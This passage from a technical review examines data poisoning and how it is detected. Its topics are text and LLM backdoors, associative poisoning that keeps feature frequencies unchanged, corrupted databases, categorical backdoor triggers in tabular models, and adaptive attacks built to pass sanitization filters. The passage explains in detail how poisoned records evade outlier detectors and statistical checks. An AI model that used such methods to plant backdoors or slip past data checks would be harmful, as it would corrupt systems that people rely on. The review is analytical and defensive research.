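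Spreading the association still changes word counts. In the SST-2 experiment, the count of "perhaps" rose from 11 to 148, which a defender with a clean reference could notice without looking at the labels. Yan, Gupta and Ren concede that their attack may not be stealthy to developers who inspect the word distribution. Each poisoned example also contains several leaning words, so adding up their scores might expose it even when no single word stands out, though neither team tried this.

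### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Both papers dealt with classifiers that choose from a short list of labels, whereas most work now concerns language models that write free text. Training examples for these models have no label column, so the defender must pick some property of the answers to count before p0 can be defined. The right property depends on what the attacker wants.

Attackers have also moved away from fixed words as triggers. *GradSentry* (2026) lists triggers made of a writing style spread over whole sentences, and others split between several parts of the input. It filters training examples by their gradients (the changes each example would make to the model) rather than by word counts. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, includes a backdoor triggered by the words "Joe Biden", which never appear in the training data, so f[w] = 0 and the words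 have no score.

General-purpose filters have done badly on some recent attacks. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual text, each set to flag 2% of the examples, about the share that was poisoned. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, whereas flagging at random would be expected to find 2% of them. A language model that judged the quality of each example also helped little. The poisoned examples were ordinary, relevant questions and answers with nothing harmful in them. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that a check for unusual word frequencies stopped standard attacks, but that some poisoned fine-tuning data survived this check and every other data-level defence they tried.

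Some later methods still measure how strongly a phrase goes with a label, but they query the model instead of counting occurrences in the data. *SLIP* (2025) has a language model extract the key phrases from an input and score how strongly each one points to a label. A poisoned model gives the trigger an extreme score, so the method drops phrases with outlying scores and infers the label from the rest.

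*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes a method that uses word frequency to score words in a suspect model. It measures the difference between a word's numerical representation in that model and in a clean model, then divides the difference by the logarithm of the word's frequency in a large body of text. Rare words whose representation has changed a lot score highest. The formula treats any frequency below 20 as 20, which keeps the rarest words from dominating the list.

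Ordinary performance tests cannot replace checks of the training data. *PoisonForge* (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight language models on data with at most 1% poisoned examples, meant to make them mention a chosen name in certain tasks. The models' scores on three standard benchmarks changed by 1.0 percentage point on average and by at most 3.4.

An audit can instead compare the suspect model with a clean one, task by task. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) measures how far the two models' outputs differ on each group of prompts and ranks the groups by that difference. In one evaluation, with seven poisoned models and 14 groups, the poisoned task, Python programming, ranked first for six of the models and sixth for the other. When both models were clean, the difference on Python prompts was between 0.91 and 1.24 times the median for the other groups. The ranking identifies the task to investigate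 but not the training records to delete, and the method requires a clean model otherwise comparable to the suspect one.

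## Corruption that keeps the checked frequencies unchanged

BITE changed how often some words occur, which a defender with a clean reference could have noticed. An attacker can avoid leaving that trace by changing which values occur together while keeping each value's overall frequency the same. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) call this associative poisoning in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*.

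The targets are generative models, which learn from a dataset to produce new examples like those in it. Researchers and companies use these synthetic examples in place of sensitive records, for example in medical imaging. If someone has linked a diagnosis to one sex in the training data, the synthetic records will probably contain the same link, and a model trained on them may learn it.

### Shifting four cells by the same amount

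The basic attack concerns two features that a record either has or lacks. Let a, b, c and d be the shares of records with neither feature, only the second, only the first, and both. The attacker adds a small amount ε to a and d and subtracts it from b and c:

| | Second absent | Second present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First absent | a + ε | b − ε | a + b |
| First present | c − ε | d + ε | c + d |
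| Total | a + c | b + d | 1 |

Every row and every column contains one +ε and one −ε, so the totals, and therefore the marginal distributions, don't change. The only limit on the size of the shift is that no cell can fall below zero, so ε can be at most the smaller of b and c. A negative ε makes the two features occur together less often.

In an invented dataset of 10,000 records, 30% have the first feature, 20% have the second, and the two are unrelated. An attacker adds the second feature to 100 records that had only the first, and removes it from 100 records that had only the second.

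| Records with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | 600 | 700 |
| First only | 2,400 | 2,300 |
| Second only | 1,400 | 1,300 |
| Neither | 5,600 | 5,700 |

There are still 3,000 records with the first feature and 2,000 with the second, so checking each feature's frequency finds nothing. A test for unlikely pairs also finds nothing, since the lowest observed-to-expected ratio in the table is 0.93. But a chi-squared test of independence gives about 29.8, a value that would be exceeded by chance about once in 20 million such tables. The test does not identify which records were altered, and deleting all 700 records with both features would remove 600 good records along with 100 altered ones.

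Mohus and colleagues measure the association with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for unrelated features and can range from −1 to 1. If the features were unrelated before the attack and have overall shares u and v, the attack changes the coefficient to

MCC = ε / √(u(1 − u)v(1 − v)).

In the example this is 0.01 / 0.183, or about 0.055. Chi-squared is the number of records times the square of the MCC, so doubling the shift quadruples the statistic.

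An attacker who can only add records needs more of them than one who can edit existing ones. Of the added records, 30% must have the first feature and 20% the second, or the checked frequencies will change. Within that limit, the association is strongest when 20% of the added records have both features, 10% have only the first, and 70% have neither. About 770 such records produce the same association as the 200 edits, and they increase the size of the dataset by nearly 8%.

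The same kind of shift can erase a real relation. The retailer's table had 8 Kenyan ski reviews, where 200 would be expected if country and product were independent, and a chi-squared of 256. Suppose an attacker changed the category of 192 other Kenyan reviews to skis, and changed 192 ski reviews from elsewhere to some other product. The table would then show exactly 200 Kenyan ski reviews, with unchanged totals and a chi-squared of zero. Mohus and colleagues prove that a suitable shift exists for any two yes-or-no features. A search for suspicious associations can't detect this version because no association remains, so the defender would have to know the original counts.

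### What the image generators learned

Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on CelebA, a collection of face photographs labelled with features such as lipstick, and on Recipe1M, a collection of food photographs with their ingredients. They used two image generators, D-GAN and DDPM-IP. For each comparison they trained ten models on clean data and ten on poisoned data. They poisoned the data by replacing some pictures with unedited ones from the same collection that had the combination of features they wanted. They then used classifiers to detect the features in the generated images.

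| Features | Generator | MCC, clean models | MCC, poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth, lipstick | D-GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| High cheekbones, male | D-GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| Open mouth, lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| High cheekbones, male | DDPM-IP | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Olive oil, eggs | D-GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |
| Vanilla extract, baking soda | D-GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |

All six changes were statistically significant, though the one for olive oil and eggs was tiny. The generators reproduced only part of the planted association. For cheekbones and sex, the largest possible shift would leave every man in the training data with high cheekbones. The cell shares in the paper imply an MCC of about 0.94 after that shift, compared with 0.44 in D-GAN's pictures.

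That shift means replacing 70,170 of the 121,599 training images, or 58%. Few real attackers could do this, and the researchers may not have done it either. They took their replacements from the fifth of the collection they had set aside for testing, about 40,500 images, so they must have replaced fewer than 70,170 unless they used some images more than once.

In a separate experiment on lipstick and open mouths, the effect on D-GAN was significant when the attacker controlled 10% of the data but not at 5%. This attack works by changing the distribution that the generator learns, so it needs more records as the dataset grows, unlike the backdoors in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

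A shift that large is also easy to find if someone counts how often the right two features occur together. Suppose that two features always appeared together or not at all in a tenth of the CelebA training images, and were unrelated in the rest. Chi-squared for the whole set would be about 1,200.

The evidence that the attack goes unnoticed in the generated images is weaker than the proof for the training data. No feature's overall frequency differed significantly between clean and poisoned models. But models trained on CelebA varied so much that the share of a model's images showing high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51%, compared with 45% of the training images. With ten clean and ten poisoned models, only a very large difference would have been significant. Mohus and colleagues also describe image quality as nearly identical, yet their tests show a significant difference in three of the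 six cases, with quality worse after poisoning in two and better in one. They argue that a real defender would have no clean models for comparison, which is usually true.

The idea also applies to features that aren't yes-or-no, because swapping one field's values between two records never changes how often any value occurs. The researchers tried this with the average amounts of red, green and blue in each picture. Only one of six attacks on D-GAN changed the association significantly, and an attack on DDPM-IP meant to strengthen an association weakened it.

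### Is it too expensive to check every pair?

Mohus and colleagues compare how well attacks hide by imagining a simple detector that knows some statistics of the clean data. They assign each attack a level according to which statistics the detector would need to catch it.

| Level | What the attack changes | What the detector must know | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The number of records | N | Grows with N | Fixed |
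| 1 | How often one feature occurs | The frequency of each feature | Grows with N × M | Grows with M |
| 2 | How often two features occur together, with each feature's own frequency unchanged | The joint frequencies of every pair | Grows with N × M² | Grows with M² |

Associative poisoning is a level-2 attack. The researchers argue that a level-2 detector is infeasible in practice because the resources it needs grow exponentially with the number of features.

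Their formula doesn't support this, because M² grows only quadratically. A dataset with 50 labelled fields has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and one with 500 has 124,750. Testing many pairs does call for a stricter threshold, which the Bonferroni correction sets by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. For 1,225 two-by-two tables, it raises the 5% chi-squared threshold from 3.84 to about 16.8, still well below the 29.8 in the example.

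Geneticists have searched far larger sets of pairs. *GWIS* (Goudey, Rawlinson and colleagues, 2013) tested all of the roughly 100 billion pairs of about 450,000 genetic markers in 5,000 people to find which pairs were associated with a disease. The search took 13 minutes on a graphics processor and 2.7 hours on a desktop computer's main processor. Researchers in that field had also called exhaustive search infeasible. *Chi8* (Al-jouie, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2015) ran a chi-squared test on all pairs of some 400,000 markers in an average of 9.6 hours on one graphics processor.

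Knowing which associations should appear in clean data is much harder. Mohus and colleagues describe high cheekbones and maleness as nearly independent in the clean CelebA data, but their counts give a chi-squared above 7,000. Poisoning that made the two attributes occur together more often would at first lower that figure, so lightly poisoned data would look less suspicious than clean data. The genetic searches had a related problem. In the rheumatoid arthritis data, Goudey and colleagues found that 99% of the 500,000 pairs ranked highest by chi-squared contained one of two markers that already predicted the disease on their own.

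With a table of joint frequencies from clean data, the defender could compare old and new counts for each pair without assuming independence. Mohus and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect data that is guaranteed clean. Their view may be too pessimistic for a company with years of its own records, but it is fair for data scraped from the web.

The other serious obstacle to detection is that the tests need labelled features. An attacker on images can pick features that nobody has labelled, such as background colour. Categorical records are less exposed because their fields are already columns, but a model may still learn properties that have no column, such as the length of a review.

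The countermeasure that Mohus and colleagues propose, but did not test, has two stages:

1. Compute a measure of association, such as mutual information, for every pair of labelled features, and flag the pairs with extreme scores.
2. Make each flagged pair independent by resampling the data, changing labels, or running the attack in reverse.

The first stage is more or less the pairwise search that the researchers call infeasible elsewhere in the paper. They acknowledge that it needs labels, that genuine associations can be stronger than planted ones, and that making several pairs independent could use up much of the data. The second stage could also do damage. If the flagged pair were beards and maleness, the defender would teach the generator to draw bearded women as often as bearded men. The researchers suggest adding a small trusted dataset or having an expert review the top pairs. Without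 one of these, the method cannot separate the attacker's associations from the rest.

### Databases that break a rule without changing the statistics

Some corruption can escape detection even when a defender counts how often values occur together in pairs of columns. In *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct*, Klein and Hoffart (2026) built databases that break a business rule while the frequencies of values in single columns and pairs of columns change by less than 0.02. They did this to test what tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables, can learn from stored values alone.

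Their synthetic sales database has three linked tables for customers, orders and the items in each order. Each corruption starts from a valid database and breaks one rule:

| Corruption | What changes | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Missing customer | About 5% of orders get a customer number that doesn't exist | Every order belongs to a listed customer |
| Group size | Items move between orders of the same customer, with totals recalculated | Limits on how many records may belong together, such as 20 items per order |
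| Calculation | Small amounts, about 0.1% of the average total, are added to some order totals and subtracted from others | The total equals the sum of the items plus tax |
| Status | One delivered order and one pending order swap status | An order may move only through permitted steps, such as pending to shipped |

Swapping the statuses of two order records is the same operation as associative poisoning. The numbers of pending and delivered orders stay the same, but one order now seems to have gone straight from pending to delivered.

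Klein and Hoffart's formal barrier uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose a classifier receives only summary statistics, half the databases are valid, and the summaries of valid and corrupted databases have distributions within 0.02 of each other. If the classifier flags a share f of the valid databases, it can flag at most f + 0.02 of the corrupted ones. Its error rate is therefore at least

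½f + ½(1 − f − 0.02) = 0.49.

Guessing has an error rate of 0.50. A larger model or more training examples can't help, because the limit comes from the input and applies to any classifier.

The argument is sound, but it requires the summaries to be distributed almost identically across many databases, which is a stronger condition than it looks. Klein and Hoffart mainly control how far the column frequencies move when they corrupt a database, but a small movement can still be easy to detect if clean data varies even less. In the 10,000-record example above, the two-feature table moved by a total variation of 0.02 (four shares changed by 0.01 each, and the distance is half the sum of the changes), and a chi-squared test readily detected the change. The claim that these particular corruptions are hard to find therefore rests more on the experiments than on the theorem.

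### Seven audits

The basic classifiers received 35 summary statistics per database, such as means, quartiles and the frequency of the most common value. Klein and Hoffart trained them on 1,000 pairs of valid and corrupted databases, tested them on 500 more, and repeated this five times. One classifier used decision trees, and the other two were tabular foundation models. All three had an accuracy of about 0.50, and varying the number of training pairs from 50 to 5,000 made no difference.

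The researchers then gave the tree-based classifier the results of seven audits, each a single database query derived from the rules:

- the number of orders whose customer doesn't exist
- the number of items whose order doesn't exist
- the number of orders with more than 20 items
- the number of customers with more than three open orders
- the largest gap between an item's stored total and its quantity times price, less discount
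- the largest gap between an order's stored total and the sum of its items plus tax
- the number of orders with a forbidden change of status

Accuracy rose to 1.00 (0.9996 in Klein and Hoffart's conference abstract), and 50 training pairs were almost enough to reach it. The table shows recall for each corruption, including recall for two models that received information about how the tables connect.

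| What the model received | Missing customer | Group size | Calculation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Individual rows of the orders table | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Links between tables (decision trees) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Links between tables (foundation model) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Summary statistics and audits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

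Corruption in the status column is easier to detect than the paper's title suggests. A valid database never contains a forbidden combination of previous and current status, so counting the combinations in those two columns reveals the corruption even if it occurs only once. The 35 statistics left out this pair of columns, and the decision trees caught every case once it was included. The model judged each order separately and the majority decided, so two bad orders could not change the result. This may explain why detection from individual rows failed.

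The strong result is for the calculation column, where neither model with links between tables could learn the discount and tax formulas from the data, and the altered totals looked ordinary. Exact rules relating a few columns, such as postcode determining city, would not express these formulas either.

Klein and Hoffart also gave two large language models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, the rules and the data in a single prompt. Of 50 valid databases, GPT-5.5 accepted none and Kimi K2.6 accepted two. At its higher effort setting, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected all 50 corrupted databases, but it misapplied the rule for new orders and so reported a forbidden change of status in every valid one too. When it could run its own queries, it still misapplied that rule, and it missed all 17 calculation errors. Klein and Hoffart present this as a stress test of two models at one moment, not as a lasting claim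 about such models.

The audits did well partly because they encode the same rules that the corruptions broke. In a second invented database, a bank ledger, audits again reached 1.00 and summary statistics 0.50. Klein and Hoffart did not test a real company's system, where some rules may be undocumented or wrong. The audits would also miss an attacker's records if they obeyed the rules. For example, a fake order with a real customer, correct tax and a permitted status passes all seven audits.

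### One field more than the test counts

If two datasets have the same counts for every set of k fields, any test that uses only those counts gives the same result for both. Such a test therefore cannot detect a change that affects only the counts for sets of k + 1 or more fields, no matter how sensitive the test or how large the dataset.

For an invented case with k = 2, suppose the retailer has 10,000 reviews spread evenly over two countries, two sources and two labels, so that each of the eight combinations has 1,250. An attacker changes 200 labels:

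| Country and source | Genuine, before | Spam, before | Genuine, after | Spam, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, app | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,300 | 1,200 |
| Norway, web form | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,200 | 1,300 |
| Kenya, app | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,200 | 1,300 |
| Kenya, web form | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,300 | 1,200 |

Norway and the app each still have 2,500 genuine reviews, and every other pair of values still occurs 2,500 times, so chi-squared is zero for country and label, source and label, and country and source. But if the retailer combines country and source into one field with four values, chi-squared for that field and the label is 16. A value that high would occur by chance in about one table in 900.

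The retailer could therefore check all sets of three fields, but an attacker could then corrupt combinations of four. Each increase in set size sharply raises the number of sets the defender must check and the number of records needed to check them. The next table shows this growth for 50 fields with 20 equally common values each, using the rule of thumb that every cell should have an expected count of at least 5.

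| Fields counted together | Sets of fields | Cells in each table | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,225 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 230,300 | 160,000 | 800,000 |

The problem is worse in real fields, because their values are not equally common. With thousands of shippers and importers, as in the container records, even many pairs of values have expected counts far below 5. Computing time is again the smaller problem. The genetic searches could already cover three fields at a time because one was always the disease and only the two markers changed, but they needed data on enough people. In simulations by Al-jouie and colleagues where the disease depended on an exclusive-or pattern similar to the one in the review table, their program found the right pair of common markers in 55 of 100 datasets with 800 people and in all 100 with 1,600.

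A defender who knows the rule relating a set of fields can check each record against it without counting. An order total, for example, depends on every quantity, price and discount in the order and on the customer's country. In a table of all those fields, almost no cell would contain more than one record. The audit instead calculates each order's total from the rule and subtracts it from the recorded total.

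Cells with few records limit attackers as well. In the simple form of associative poisoning, changing the association between country and label can also change country's association with category or source, which may reveal the attack. Mohus and colleagues describe a version that avoids this by making the change separately within each group of records that match on all the other chosen features. They did not test it on a generator because the groups soon become so small that too few suitable images are available to swap in.

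## Backdoor triggers made of ordinary categorical values

A backdoor needs far fewer records than associative poisoning because the model only has to learn one pattern, the trigger. In an image, the trigger is often a small patch of pixels in one corner. The patch can be almost any colour, and the rest of the image is unchanged.

In a table, the trigger is a combination of field values, such as Kenya, skis and app in the same record. A table may have only a dozen fields, and a single field can sway the model's prediction. An attacker also can't change a country slightly, because the field has no intermediate values between Norway and Kenya.

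A trigger's values may be new to the data or ordinary. If the retailer's reviews have only come through the app, the web form and the partner feed, anyone who compares the source field with a list of known sources will find a new value such as "kiosk". Kenya, skis and app all appear in the data already, so only their combination can reveal the attack.

### Unseen values and common ones

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of trigger in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*. They trained three neural networks designed for tables (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer) on data about forests, particle physics, loans and astronomical objects.

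Each unseen trigger value exceeded one numeric field's maximum by 10% of the field's range. Poisoning 3% of the records brought the attack's success rate close to 100% in all but one case, even with the least effective field. Much less poisoning was often enough. On the forest data, the attack on TabNet needed only 37 poisoned records, or 0.01% of the training set. It needed 121 if the attacker altered only records that already had the target label.

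Using two or three fields instead of one slightly reduced the number of poisoned records needed. Above a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the extra fields mostly made no difference. SAINT was the exception, especially on the astronomical data.

To build a trigger from ordinary values, Pleiter and colleagues took the three fields that mattered most to the predictions and set each to its most common value, after checking that no clean record had all three. This attack needed a poisoning rate of up to 3%, and its average success rate against SAINT on the astronomical data was still only 90%. The researchers attribute the higher poisoning rate to the model having to learn the combination, since no single value should set off the backdoor. Common values took several times as many poisoned records as each field's minimum, which is within the normal range but presumably rarer. With minimums, a rate of 0.4%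 was enough in every case except SAINT on the astronomical data.

Triggers that use unseen values still work on newer models. Tabular foundation models read labelled records, called the context, when they make a prediction instead of training on them. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger in 10 of the 2,000 context records for a network-intrusion task. TabPFN-2.5 then classified 95.9% of attacks carrying the trigger as harmless, and TabICL classified 99.7% as harmless. But the trigger set its fields to ten standard deviations above the mean, which a simple range check would catch.

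### CatBack turns categories into numbers

The 2023 triggers used numeric fields. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025), presented at a network security symposium in February 2026, extended the attack to categorical fields.

Their method gives each category a number that depends on how often it occurs. The most common category becomes 0, and a category that occurs once becomes 1. Suppose 10,000 reviews consist of 5,000 from the app, 3,000 from the web form, 1,500 from the partner feed and 500 taken by phone. The codes are then 0, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. (Categories with equal counts get slightly different codes.)

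Once every field is in numeric form, the attacker can calculate one shift for the whole table, a fixed amount to add to each field. It moves records towards the target label while keeping them close to the most common values. The attacker applies the shift to a random sample of records, gives them the target label and converts the numbers back into categories. The finished table contains only category names that were there before.

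The researchers tested the attack on five datasets, which cover census records with an income label, bank marketing, forest types, card fraud and particle physics. The card fraud and particle physics data have no categorical fields, and the 44 categorical fields in the forest data are yes-or-no columns, so the evidence about ordinary categories comes mainly from the census and bank data. The researchers attacked the three models from the 2023 study and XGBoost, which uses decision trees. For XGBoost, they calculated the shift on TabNet to imitate an attacker who doesn't know the victim's model.

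They poisoned 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the records. At 1%, the attack success rate was above 90% in most cases. The lowest figures were 82.6% on the census data and 84.7% on the bank data, excluding a printed 10.00% that is almost certainly a misprint for 100.0%. Accuracy on clean records barely changed. They also compared three attacks at a poisoning rate of 2%. The first, adapted from an image attack called BadNets, amounts to setting about one field to a random valid value.

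| Dataset | Model | Random value | Three common values (2023) | CatBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | FT-Transformer | 86.8% | 15.2% | 99.6% |
| Census | SAINT | 87.8% | 17.5% | 93.4% |
| Census | TabNet | 53.0% | 2.0% | 97.1% |
| Census | XGBoost | 100.0% | 18.6% | 99.5% |
| Bank | FT-Transformer | 96.0% | 28.8% | 99.9% |
| Bank | SAINT | 95.9% | 78.1% | 100.0% |
| Bank | TabNet | 73.0% | 24.2% | 88.2% |
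| Bank | XGBoost | 99.7% | 99.3% | 97.3% |

On the three larger datasets, every attack succeeded more than 93% of the time, so CatBack had little room to do better. CatBack also worked on Google's automated training service, where it succeeded at least 97% of the time on all five datasets and the platform gave no warning.

The older attack may have done poorly on the census data because its trigger was too common. If three values already occur together in 10,000 clean records, and 20% of those records have the target label, adding 320 poisoned records raises that share only to 22.5%, which is too low for the model to predict the target label when it sees the trigger.

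The researchers tried no poisoning rate below 1%, so these results don't establish how few records CatBack needs. That rate is about 260 records in the census training set, close to the 250 documents in the language-model experiments, but tens of thousands in the particle physics data. Some of the success may also come from the shift itself rather than the poisoning, because the attacker chooses a shift that already pushes a clean model towards the target label. The success rates above don't separate the two effects.

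CatBack also depends on the attacker seeing the data. When the attacker could see only a tenth of it, the success rate on the bank data fell to between 52% and 83%, depending on the model, but stayed between 88% and 95% on the census data.

### Two outlier detectors that missed it

Tajalli and colleagues checked whether two common outlier detectors could find the poisoned records. According to Seldon's *Isolation Forest outlier detection on KDD Cup ‘99 dataset*, Isolation Forest picks a field at random and splits the data at a random value between the field's minimum and maximum. It keeps splitting until each record is alone. A record that needs few splits is probably an outlier, because it lies far from the rest.

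DBSCAN instead groups records by density. It starts from records that have at least a chosen number of neighbours within a chosen distance, and joins nearby ones into groups. It treats any record outside all the groups as an outlier.

The researchers report detailed counts for the census and forest data, with 2% of the records poisoned. The chance column gives the expected number of poisoned records found by flagging the same number of records at random.

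| Detector | Dataset | Records flagged | Poisoned records found | Expected by chance | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | Census | 520 | 0 of 520 | 10 | 0 |
| Isolation Forest | Forest | 9,296 | 0 of 9,296 | 186 | 0 |
| DBSCAN | Census | 14,298 | 94 of 520 | 285 | 0.013 |
| DBSCAN | Forest | 65,202 | 2,123 of 9,296 | 1,304 | 0.057 |

The paper reports that DBSCAN's F-score was 0.014 on the forest data and never exceeded 0.02, but the paper's own counts give 0.057 for the forest data. Even with the higher score, DBSCAN would hardly help a defender, since about 97% of the forest records it flagged were clean.

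Isolation Forest did worse than random flagging, which suggests that the poisoned records were more typical than the clean ones. That fits the attack's design, because the shift favours common values. The DBSCAN test is weaker evidence because it flagged 55% of all records in the census data. Its settings were wrong for that table, and an analyst would have changed them before drawing any conclusion.

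Neither detector gives the label a special role, and better settings would not fix this problem. An analyst could add the label as another column, but in the census data it would be one of thirteen columns. Isolation Forest would split on it about one time in thirteen, and it would make up a small part of the distance DBSCAN calculates between two records.

Isolation Forest and DBSCAN both look for records that lie far from the others. If 320 records share the values Kenya, skis and app, they lie close together, so Isolation Forest needs many splits to separate them and DBSCAN treats them as a dense cluster. Neither method checks whether nearly all of them have the same label.

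Defences that examine the trained model had mixed results. Spectral Signatures looks for records that produce unusual patterns inside the network. It separated poisoned from clean records in most of the 2023 experiments, but mostly failed when Pleiter and colleagues built the trigger from the values most common among records with the target label. Against CatBack, it failed in more than 75% of cases, even though the researchers supplied the poisoning rate and set it to remove one and a half times that share of the data.

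### Counting labels within each combination

A co-occurrence test for backdoors would count how often each combination of values occurs and how often it appears with each label. The calculations below apply the text filters' z-score to combinations of values instead of words.

Suppose an income table has 32,000 records, a quarter of them labelled high income. One combination of three values occurs in 40 records, 10 of them labelled high income, so it has no relation to the label. An attacker adds 320 records with this combination, all labelled high income. The label now applies to 330 of the 360 records, and the z-score is 28.6. Chance alone would almost never produce a score above 5, even among tens of thousands of combinations. If the combination had never occurred in clean data, as was the case for the combination of three common values in the 2023 study, the score would be 30.4.

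Repetition helps the defender here because each of the 320 copies adds to the evidence that the combination goes with one label. In the ratio test, the same copies would mask an unlikely pair.

But a high score doesn't prove that a combination is a trigger. If half the people in the table are married and 45% of them have high incomes, marriage alone scores about 58. The observed-to-expected ratio separates the two better, at 1.8 for marriage and 3.6 for the trigger, but some legitimate combinations will have high ratios too. A clean reference dataset would help more, because it would show that the combination's support had risen from 40 to 360.

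The score of 28.6 applies only if all the poisoned records share one combination, which CatBack does not guarantee. It applies the same shift to every record, so records that start with different values can end with different values. Tajalli and colleagues describe each poisoned record as "unique to each original sample". With the codes above, adding 0.3 to the source turns app into web form, web form into partner feed, and partner feed into phone. Phone stays phone because the attack caps codes at the highest one in use.

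The next table shows the same 320 records spread evenly over several combinations. Each combination also occurs in 40 clean records, 10 of which are labelled high income.

| Combinations used | Poisoned records in each | Share labelled high income | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 92% | 28.6 |
| 8 | 40 | 63% | 7.5 |
| 32 | 10 | 40% | 2.3 |
| 80 | 4 | 32% | 0.9 |

At 32 combinations, the signal is no longer distinguishable from noise. The attack may also move records into combinations already associated with the target label, which makes the extra labels even less surprising.

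A large shift has the opposite effect. Subtracting 1 from every source's code would turn all four sources into "app", so the poisoned records would all have the same value in that field, whatever their original source. Several fields like this could form a fixed combination. Even one shared value could be detectable. If it occurred in 1,600 clean records and had no relation to the label, 320 poisoned records would raise its z-score to 11.8, although legitimate values like marriage can score much higher. The published results do not include a count of the combinations that CatBack leaves behind, so it is unknown how often this happens.

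The forest data has 44 yes-or-no columns for wilderness area and soil type, and each record should have exactly one of each. The published procedure doesn't seem to stop a shifted record from ending up with two soil types or none. A rule that counts the soil types in each record would catch either error without any statistics.

Neither Pleiter and colleagues nor Tajalli and colleagues ran a test that counts labels within combinations, and no published test of this kind on table backdoors has been found. The test would also be weak against very small attacks. In a context where labels are equally common, the 10 poisoned records in the network-intrusion experiment would give a score of only about 3, so the range check is the better tool there.

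The closest thing to such a test is in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026), which examines an attack without a trigger. The attacker adds an exact copy of the record to be classified to the model's context, with the wrong label. Across 30 datasets, one copy reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's, and three copies reversed almost all of them. A z-score provides little information about a combination that appears in only one or two records, so Alparslan proposes searching the context for duplicates of the new record before each prediction.

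All 30 datasets had only numeric fields, where legitimate duplicates are rare. Only 17 of the 1,480 records under test had a duplicate in the unpoisoned context. In a table with a few categorical fields, thousands of legitimate records may be identical, so a duplicate alone is not evidence of poisoning. The retailer would have to compare the duplicates' labels, and a single wrong label among thousands of correct ones would probably not change the prediction.

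## Attackers who optimise against a known filter

Most of the attacks so far were designed to be effective first, then tested against whatever filters were available. An adaptive attacker starts with the filter and looks for the most harmful records that pass it. The question is how much damage an attacker can still do when every bad record has to pass.

### The attacker's problem

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, were the first to study this question systematically. In their version, the attacker chooses a set of poisoned records to

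maximise the trained model's error on test data,

subject to

number of poisoned records = ε × number of clean records, and

score(record) < threshold, for every poisoned record.

The defender computes the scores from the clean and poisoned records together, deletes everything above the threshold and trains on the rest.

The retailer's partner feed was a small example of the same kind of problem, in which an attacker could mislabel up to 139 advertisements without exceeding the chi-squared limit of 3.84. In associative poisoning, the attacker must instead keep the frequencies within each individual field unchanged.

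Koh and colleagues tested five filters, each of which deleted the highest-scoring 5% of the records in each class:

| Filter | What gives a record a high score |
|---|---|
| L2 | It lies far from the average of its class |
| Slab | It lies far from that average along the line joining the two class averages |
| Loss | A model trained on all the data predicts its label badly |
| SVD | The main patterns of variation in the data describe it poorly |
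| k-NN | It lies far from its fifth nearest neighbour |

Two of the four datasets were text, reduced to counts of each word. One contained 4,137 emails from the company Enron, labelled as spam or not, and the other contained 25,000 film reviews from IMDB. The remaining two datasets were images. The model was a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word. An attack counted as a success only if it substantially raised the error against each of the five filters in turn.

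Adding 3% poisoned data, about 124 emails for Enron and 750 reviews for IMDB, raised test error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The filters deleted more records than the attacker had added, but the deleted records were not the poisoned ones. By contrast, none of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried evaded the filters, because they were not designed to.

### Why the filters failed

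The k-NN, SVD and loss filters failed because of masking. Six copies of one strange record are each other's nearest neighbours, so each has a distance of zero to its fifth nearest. Enough copies also become one of the main patterns of variation in the data. Training tends to fit a repeated record better than a lone one, so the repeated record's loss falls. The ratio test for shipping records had the same weakness.

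The L2 and slab filters are harder to defeat by masking, because 3% of the data can't move a class average very far. But this stability also makes the filters predictable, so the attacker can work out almost exactly which records they will accept and choose the most harmful ones. No single record has to be extreme, because the damage comes from many mildly unusual records that all push the model the same way.

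Koh and colleagues prove that, for two common kinds of linear model, an attacker loses no power by having to repeat records. If some set of acceptable poisoned records produces a certain model, then a set no larger, made up of copies of only two records (one for each label), produces the same model. The proof assumes that the set of acceptable records is fixed and convex, and it allows fractional copies. Word counts have to be whole numbers, so the attacker must round them, and the filter then catches a few of the poisoned records.

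Deleting duplicates sounds like an easy answer, but an attacker can vary the copies slightly.

The attackers saw the clean training data and the test data, and they knew the filters and how the defender trained the model. Koh and colleagues accept that real attackers may know less, but they want defences that work even against attackers who know this much.

Unlike the automatic filters, a person might notice that a poisoned email's word counts don't correspond to any sensible message. A defender with trusted test data would also notice the 24% error rate. A backdoor would be harder to detect by measuring test error.

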